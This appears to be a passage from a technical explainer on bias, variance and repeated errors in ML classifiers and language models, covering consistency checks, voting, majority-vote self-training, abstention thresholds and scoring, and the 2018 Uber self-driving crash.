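For example, suppose two of hospital B's patients do not have pneumonia, so the right confidence in "pneumonia" is 0 for each. The table shows illustrative confidences from the five copies.

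| | Confidence in "pneumonia" | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with haze | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.008 | 0.648 |
| Scan without haze | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.182 |

Averaging the five outputs removes the variance but not the squared bias. This halves the error on the second scan, where one copy was badly wrong, but hardly changes it on the first, where every copy misidentified the haze as fluid. In general, averaging n independent outputs divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged.

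Which errors count as bias depends on what the tester varies. B's installed copy gives the same output every time it processes the same scan, so over repeated runs all of its error is bias. If the installed copy is the one that gave 0.9 on the second scan, running it again will never reveal the error, but comparing it with the other four copies will. To reveal the error on the scan with haze, B would have to change something other than the run or the seed.

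### Reasoning length and model size

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of language models' error comes from variance. They call this share *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if every run makes the same error, and 1 if the errors cancel out when averaged.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers varied the random seed and the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure uses logarithms of probabilities, but a version using squared differences gave similar results.

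The varying share was larger on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. Runs longer than the median for their question had a much larger varying share than shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the varying share for every model except Sonnet 4.

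Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, the share of the remaining error due to variance fell on the easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise even when larger models vary less, if their bias falls faster than their variance. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.12 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.08 to 0.05, the share due to variance rises from 40% to 50%.

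Averaging answers from repeated runs helps more on long, hard tasks, where more of the error varies between runs. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging can remove this varying error by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. On easy questions, a larger share of a big model's remaining error is the same on every run, so averaging helps less. Averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions are hard to undo.

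Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe their models' training objectives suited the test tasks, and they worry that bias would dominate where the objective is poorly specified. Hospital B is in a similar position, because nothing in A's training penalised mistaking haze for fluid. The study also assumes that every label is right, so label errors could show up as bias.

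### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors. They asked a language model each question once at temperature 0 and 15 times at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if the other 15 answers all had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

This definition is strict. If a model has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each run, the chance that all 15 samples match it is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%. More than half of such errors would count as inconsistent, although a user who asked two or three times would usually get the same answer each time.

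The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 60 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 100 and 60. Self-consistent errors make up 17% of the small model's errors and 38% of the larger model's. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but repeating a question will expose a smaller share of them.

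This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions, since both of Tan and colleagues' datasets ask for short facts. It does not show that repeated errors also make up a growing share of all errors on long tasks.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on two test sets they had built with the same number of wrong answers, one with only inconsistent errors and the other with only self-consistent ones. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

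| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54. It can do worse than chance because a model's answers vary almost not at all when it makes these errors, but do vary on some questions it gets right.

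The other three detectors don't compare samples, yet they also did much worse on self-consistent errors. Models tend to assign a high probability to an answer they give every time, and to confirm it when asked. The probe did best, but it had learned from labelled answers to questions from the same dataset. When the researchers trained it on trivia instead, its AUROC on self-consistent science errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

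### Do different models make the same errors?

The last row of the table uses a second language model as a checker. This model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's internal activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model processes the answer only once, so this takes less compute than sampling many new answers.

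The gain from adding a second model depended on which model was used. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the first probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a small Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and adding a small Llama model raised it to 0.845. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the best result, 0.879. A Qwen model of about the same size reached 0.869, but the best weight for the first model's own probe was then zero, so the gain came from replacing that probe rather than combining it with a second one.

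Tan and colleagues tried this method because they had noticed that models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this figure understates how often Llama would fail to catch Qwen's errors. If Llama repeated Qwen's wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, the question would not count towards the 9.6%, although a user who asked Llama once would probably get that wrong answer. Llama is also much larger, so it will answer correctly some questions that Qwen cannot.

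Hägele and colleagues, however, cite Kim and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2025) as evidence that different models' errors become much more alike as the models become larger and more capable. If so, using one model to check another may catch fewer errors with stronger models than it did with older ones. Developers who plan to use such a check should measure, on their own questions, how often the second model repeats the first model's errors.

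Software engineers encountered the same problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, but in a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent.

Networks can share failures without copying or a common training set if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each network independently fails on half of those, and no network fails on the rest. Each network then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two networks would both fail on 0.005² = 0.0025% of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times as many. Unfamiliar inputs are likely to be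 hard for many networks at once, so a second network will often be least useful as a check on those inputs.

### The same 719 questions, ten times each

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT became more consistent without making fewer repeated errors. They asked it ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles was true, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. They scored the answers by whether the published study had supported the hypothesis.

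| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

ChatGPT was more consistent in 2025 than in 2024 only because it got more hypotheses right every time. The share it got wrong every time stayed at 13.9%. Because its overall error rate fell from 23.5% to 20%, these hypotheses accounted for a larger share of its wrong answers, up from 59% (13.9/23.5) to 70% (13.9/20).

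The last row of the table suggests that the errors repeat because ChatGPT nearly always answered "true", and so missed most of the unsupported hypotheses. The paper adjusts the 80% accuracy for guessing by assuming that a guess is right half the time, which gives 60%. This figure is too high. Even if GPT-5 mini was right about every supported hypothesis, it could reach 80% overall only if at most 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and right at least 76% of the time, at most 4 percentage points below GPT-5 mini.

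Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, which would expose some unstable answers. But when all ten of GPT-5 mini's answers agreed, they were wrong in 16% of cases (13.9/86.8), not much less than the 20% error rate of a single answer. The researchers acknowledge that a published study can reach the wrong conclusion, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

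### When voting makes answers worse

A common way to make a system more consistent is to run it several times and take the most common answer. This helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the runs are independent. A vote of five runs is right if at least three of them are. If each run has a 70% chance of being right, the vote has a chance of

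0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 84%.

For a 40% chance per run, the same formula gives 32%. The table also shows how often two separate votes on the harder question would agree.

| Runs in each vote | Easier question: vote is right | Harder question: vote is right | Harder question: two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 96% |

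On the harder question, more runs make the system more consistent but less likely to be right. An average over many questions can hide this. If half of the questions are of each kind, voting with five runs raises average accuracy from 55% to 58%, even though it lowers accuracy on the harder half. If 80% of the questions are of the harder kind, voting lowers the average from 46% to 42%. A developer who adopted voting because it worked on familiar questions could therefore make the system worse on unfamiliar ones.

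Voting across runs works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. If 40% of runs give the right answer and the other 60% are split among six wrong ones, the right answer will usually get the most votes. Voting is therefore most dangerous when something leads many runs to the same wrong answer.

### Training on the majority answer

Some developers train a model on the answer it gives most often to each question, which lets it learn from unlabeled questions. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often.

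*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited this kind of training on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model answered 256 mathematics problems eight times each, and the researchers then trained it on the solutions that agreed with the majority. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds and tested the results on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 percentage points. When the training solutions came from a larger model instead, accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points.

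Xu and colleagues also counted the problems that the model solved most of the time before training but failed most of the time afterwards. In a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, 88 switched in this way after majority-vote training. Some of those changes could be chance, so they ran an untrained copy through the same tests, and only about 8 problems appeared to switch.

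Wrong majority answers can't explain all of this damage. Training only on solutions with the right final answer broke 106 problems, even though it raised the model's average accuracy on the set by 5.6 points. Training a model on its own solutions seems to do some harm even when the answers are right. The audit covers only one model and a short training run, so it does not show that longer training would fail in the same way.

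Another version of the method rewards the model for matching the majority and penalises it for other answers. With all three seeds, this training made the model repeat itself endlessly on the competition problems. In one of those runs, a developer who watched only the votes would have thought that training was going well. Between two rounds, the average share of votes for the majority answer rose from 78% to 86%, and the majority was also right more often, but the share of test answers that the model failed to finish within the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

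In their comparison with an untrained copy, Xu and colleagues also directly tested why answers vary at temperature zero. When they sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of 200 answers changed between right and wrong from one run to the next, compared with only 4 when they sent one request at a time. This supports the explanation that most of the variation comes from how servers group requests.

### The consistency dilemma

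A model can also be consistent because it approves whatever it has just written. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used 12 tests, none of which needed labels, to check whether ten models judged their own outputs by the same standard they had used to write them. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, it lists examples of a concept and later judges whether they are valid.

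For 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, the researchers measured how often the model made mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency made more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The researchers estimate that a rise in self-consistency from 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, goes with about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

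This relation exists only between models. Within a single model, the concepts that it applied more consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66). The finding therefore rests mainly on a comparison of ten models, which also differ in many other ways. This correlation does not show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

One of the 12 tests also accounts for much of the relation. It measures whether a model will write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions, such as advice that leaves out when to seek urgent care. A model that readily approves incomplete answers would do well on the test and badly on the medical cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

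Scoring mistakes caused the apparent reversal that Mehta found on hard questions, so this result is the stronger evidence that more consistent behaviour can accompany more errors. Self-consistency is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another, though this evidence doesn't justify preferring the less consistent model.

### Logical checks between related questions

Asking a related question can sometimes expose an error that every run repeats, which asking the same question again can't do. Suppose a model always gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. These add up to 130%, so at least one is too high, and the two errors total at least 30 percentage points. Calculating this minimum requires no labels, and neither does calculating the lower limit of D/2 on the average error of copies that disagree.

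The conflict between a model's probabilities can be measured by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. This works whichever rule of probability they break, so different kinds of contradictions can be compared on the same scale. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that an event will happen and a 60% probability that it won't. A bettor who treats these probabilities as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the bettor both tickets collects $1.30 and pays out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 30 cents.

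Fluri and colleagues applied four kinds of check to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as world records, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
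| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For any two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires the chance of B times the chance of A given B to equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A, because both products are the chance that both events happen. If a model gives B a 20% chance and A a 60% chance given B, the chance of both is 12%. If it also gives A a 50% chance and B a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%. At least one of the four forecasts must therefore be wrong, although each looks reasonable alone.

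To see how much of this was random variation, the researchers also asked identical questions four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test, so repeating the questions unchanged would not have revealed most of them.

These models are old, and newer ones probably do better on the simple checks. But improving on one check does not guarantee improving on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. If developers train a model to pass particular checks, testers will need different ones to find out whether its answers have become more coherent in general.

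Hospital B could run a similar check on patients who were scanned at A shortly before being transferred to B. If the classifier outputs "clear" for A's scan and "pneumonia" for B's, one of the outputs is probably wrong, unless the illness developed in between. If this happens often, and nearly always in the same direction, B has good reason to suspect its scanner. The check could reveal the haze even though all five copies agree on every scan from B.

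### Changing the wording or the language

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) tests whether a model's answers depend on the wording or language of a question. The test draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Someone who knows that both are Venus should give the same facts about each. The researchers had GPT-3.5 translate or reword questions itself, so that both versions should mean the same thing to the model, and then compared its answers to the two versions.

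When GPT-3.5 was asked the same question about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing twice, its answers matched 88.9% of the time. When the question was reworded, they matched only 61.5% of the time. Rewording therefore exposed many errors that repeating the question did not.

Many other errors survived rewording. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer twice on 88.9% of these questions when the wording was identical and on 61.5% when it changed. It was right on fewer than 38% of them, so it must have repeated a wrong answer on at least 50.9% (88.9 − 38) with identical wording and at least 23.5% (61.5 − 38) after rewording.

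Comparing a model's answers across languages also can't reveal an error that the model repeats in each language. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that answers Marrakesh instead of Rabat in English and then gives the German name for Marrakesh in German.

### False answers that fit together

Logical checks can find only errors that conflict with other answers. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance is almost useless, but it passes three of the four checks in the table. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rewording a question doesn't change its forecast, and both sides of Bayes' rule are 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

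More detailed sets of wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco might also place the parliament there and deny that Rabat is the capital. Asking more questions about Morocco would then make its answers look better supported. Similarly, if B's classifier mistook the haze for fluid on every scan, it would pass any check that compared B's scans only with each other. Comparing them with A's scans of the same patients would reveal the error because A's scanner does not add the haze.

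A single answer from outside the system can show that a coherent set of answers is false. Once someone establishes that Rabat is Morocco's capital, the model's other claims about the capital must change too. Similarly, if laboratory tests show that 20 of B's patients do not have pneumonia, and the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for 15 of them, B would know that the classifier makes many false alarms on such patients, even if its outputs are consistent with each other.

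## Deciding what the system should do when it may be wrong

Hospital B's installed copy is wrong on about 16% of its scans, and no score B could calculate would identify all of those errors. B therefore has to decide which outputs to act on and what to do with the other scans. Whether to act on an output depends on how likely it is to be right, how serious an error would be, and what the system could do instead.

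### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining to answer earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − L(1 − p).

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). When L is 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When L is 4, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.8, and when L is 9, above 0.9.

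Declining usually has a downside too, such as taking up a radiologist's time. If declining loses c points, the system should answer when p is greater than (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and c = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

The two possible errors at B also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed pneumonia is as bad as 50 extra readings by a radiologist, and unnecessary treatment is as bad as 5. If q is the chance of pneumonia, the average loss, measured in readings, is 50q for reporting "clear", 5(1 − q) for reporting "pneumonia", and 1 for asking a radiologist, who we assume is always right. The system should then report "clear" only if q is below 0.02, report "pneumonia" only if q is above 0.8, and otherwise ask a radiologist. A "clear" output with a score of 0.55 leaves a 45% chance of pneumonia, so sending that patient home would have an average loss of 22.5 readings,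 compared with 1 for asking a radiologist.

These rules depend on an output's real chance of being right, and a network's confidence may be a poor estimate of that chance on unfamiliar inputs. With L = 9, an output with a confidence of 0.95 seems to earn 0.5 points on average. If such outputs are right only 70% of the time, they lose 2 points on average.

### Answering fewer cases

A system that declines its least confident cases usually has a lower error rate on the rest. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*. The table shows illustrative results for the installed copy on 1,000 labelled scans from A and on B's sample of 300.

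| Lowest confidence accepted | A: scans answered | A: errors among them | B: scans answered | B: errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 (100%) | 40 (4.0%) | 300 (100%) | 48 (16.0%) |
| 0.70 | 960 (96%) | 24 (2.5%) | 267 (89%) | 36 (13.5%) |
| 0.90 | 850 (85%) | 8 (0.9%) | 210 (70%) | 23 (11.0%) |
| 0.99 | 600 (60%) | 2 (0.3%) | 120 (40%) | 11 (9.2%) |

If A wants fewer than 1% of the answers to be wrong, it can set the threshold at 0.90 and have radiologists read the other 15% of scans. At B, the same threshold leaves 11% of the answers wrong. Without labels, B could see that coverage had fallen from 85% to 70%, but not that the system's answers were about 12 times as likely to be wrong as at A. None of the thresholds in the table would meet A's target at B.

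With L = 9, the 210 answers at B would earn 187 points and lose 207, so B would do better to decline every scan. A threshold of 0.99 would gain 10 points. But with 11 errors in 120 scans, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, so B can't be sure that even these answers are worth giving. B has to set the threshold using its own labelled scans, and 300 scans are too few for that.

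B could instead answer only when all five copies agree. It would then answer 82% of its sample and get 12% of those answers wrong, about the same as with a confidence threshold between 0.70 and 0.90.

*Two Out of Three (ToT)* (Lee and Vijayan, 2025) tested a related rule on image classifiers. A second program crops each photo to the object the network named, and the network then classifies the crop. If the two outputs disagree, the system rejects the first as unreliable. On ordinary photos, the system rejected about 6% of the networks' outputs, and the rest were more accurate. Blurring the crops made the accepted outputs more accurate still, but it also made the system reject more outputs. With enough blur, the rule also caught more than 80% of adversarially altered photos. Those photos were of familiar classes, so the results don't show how well the rule would work on images from a new scanner.

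*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests a rule for models that process both images and text. The model answers each question ten times, and the system declines to answer unless more than five of the answers agree. Like semantic entropy, this rule misses errors that the model repeats across runs.

### What to do instead of answering

Declining prevents a wrong output, but somebody still has to deal with the case.

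| Response | At hospital B | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Report "no result" | The user can get the answer another way | The case is forgotten |
| Ask | Request a second scan or the patient's temperature | Someone has the missing information | The reply is also unreliable |
| Hand over to a person | Send the scan to a radiologist | The person has time and is better at these cases | The person is overloaded or not paying attention |
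| Take a cautious default | Keep the patient in hospital until someone reads the scan | One action is acceptable whatever the truth is | Frequent false alarms make it too expensive |

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear engineers often give systems a safe mode for when uncertainty exceeds a set limit. The designers have to choose the safe action, because the network's default may not be safe. For example, if B's copies drifted towards a constant output, that output would be "clear", the less cautious of the two classes.

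Handing cases over to people works only if they have time to review them. Suppose B takes 100 scans a day and its radiologists have time for 20 extra readings. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, the system would send them 30 scans, so either 10 would wait or the radiologists would have to hurry.

Asking for more information can make a case worth answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 (L = 9), and declining earns 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then loses an average of 2 points. If a second scan would raise that chance to 97%, answering would earn an average of 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 points, so requesting the scan would be better than declining if fewer than 0.7 points were deducted for it.

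### Asking a question: an audit of financial advice

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single question helps when part of the input is unreliable. In a US survey, 41% of households gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks when asked again two years later. The researchers gave seven language models two profiles for each of 800 surveyed households, differing only in the answer about risk, and asked what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

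When the researchers sent the same profile twice, the recommended share changed by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the household's answer about risk had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. A tester who only repeated the prompts would have found the advice very consistent and missed the uncertainty in the client's answer. These were ordinary requests, but the problem is also relevant to unfamiliar inputs.

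Some of the households may really have changed their minds, especially since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But in another group, whose members answered twice within six months with no crisis in between, the advice still changed by 11 to 18 points on average.

Test theory suggests how strongly an adviser should react to a changed answer. Let ρ be the reliability of the answer, which the researchers estimated from the correlation between the two surveys, and let R² be the share of its variation that age, income and the other facts in the profile predict. The adviser should then count only a fraction

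λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

of any change. Here ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79 = 0.33. If a client moves one step on the four-step risk scale, the adviser should assume that the client's real attitude has moved by a third of a step. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. That estimate relies on several assumptions, including that ρ measures the answer's reliability correctly. If the true reliability were 0.8, the advice of six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too much, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard.

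Bakshi and colleagues then tested two remedies on 200 of the households. One added a warning to the prompt that people often change their answer to the risk question. The other asked the client one question about the changed answer. In one script, the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, and in another, the client replied that the change was deliberate.

| | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
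|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Add the warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models react less to every changed answer, including the deliberate ones. It also led them to recommend that clients who had refused all risk put an average of 22% of their assets in stocks, compared with 4% without the warning. Asking the client about a changed answer avoids this because the reply shows whether the change was deliberate.

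This was a best case for asking because the researchers supplied the question and the replies were always clear. A real client might be unsure, and a real system would have to detect when it needed to ask. Still, the comparison suggests B should take a second scan or check for symptoms when it can. Lowering confidence on every scan from the new scanner would also weaken the correct outputs.

### Scoring rules for language models

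A language model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that response. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer that contains made-up facts.

Scoring models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in their error rates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers about three quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini declines to answer much more often and makes far fewer errors.

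Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This formula is the answering rule solved for L. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75, the paper suggests a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the model's expected score whenever it had more than a 67% chance of being right.

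A later version of the proposal, described in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model should still answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Compared with always declining, its average gain is

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

At a threshold of t = 0.75, a model that answers 80% of the questions and gets 70% of those right scores 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.04, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always declined.

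*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also tests whether open language models use the stated threshold. With t = 0.75, the models declined an average of 20% of questions, but 91% when a line added to the prompt told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have made them decline more often, but the share they declined fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording of the reply options and hardly at all to how bad an error would be. A tester who looked only at how often they declined could easily mistake this for caution.

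### Recognising questions that have no answer

Sometimes no amount of knowledge would be enough to answer a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug their dog needs at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information, while others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern something nobody knows.

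Researchers tested 20 models from the time of GPT-4o and o1. The models recognised almost all the questions in one set about things nobody knows as unanswerable, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two such models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were based on, even on mathematics and science questions. They often made up information that the question left out, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt during their reasoning. Another language model decided whether each response counted as abstaining. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real. *Answering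 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so.

Newer models also have trouble abstaining when they direct robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 image-instruction pairs. When the instruction mentioned an object that was not in the image, the models abstained in 41.3% of cases. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they abstained in only 2.6%. A robot told to fetch "the cup" from a table with three cups would nearly always pick one, although asking would usually be easy. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference.

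Testers can also ask about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a system's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. This makes invented concepts more useful for testing how a system handles unfamiliar questions, though the result may not hold for every subject.

Developers can train models to decline to answer by rewarding them for it. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) puts the reward for abstaining in the prompt as a one-sentence description of the risk, with values from 0.2 to 0.8. The aim is for one model to abstain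 more often as the harm from a wrong answer increases. To check whether the model has learned this, a tester would need to change only the stated reward in the prompt.

### The cost of declining too often

A system can also decline questions that it would have answered correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a system that combined an instruction to abstain with another safeguard. The system answered correctly or abstained appropriately on 96% to 98% of 50 test questions, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined 10% of the questions that had an answer. The 10% figure is a rough estimate because the test had so few questions.

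How much these lost answers lower the score depends on L. Suppose a system would be right on 95% of 900 answerable questions but declines 90 of them at random. On average, it loses 85.5 right answers and avoids 4.5 wrong ones. With L = 4, this lowers the expected score by 85.5 − 4 × 4.5 = 67.5 points. Declining the 90 questions would raise the expected score only if L were above 19.

Testers can miss this cost if their test contains only questions that a model should decline. The same paper includes a 100-question test of this kind, and a model that always declined would get a perfect score on it. Testers need to include answerable questions and report how many of those the model declines.

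### The Uber crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed record of the system's outputs.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
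|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

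The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and from how that type of object usually moves, such as a vehicle following its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road, and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the lane beside the car.

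The changing classifications were a sign that something was wrong, but the system did not slow the car in response. It could have done so without knowing what the object was. The car was travelling at 44.8 mph and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Even within the system's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the car travelled nearly 19 metres, and the system gave the operator no warning. By the end of it, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to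 make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

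The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

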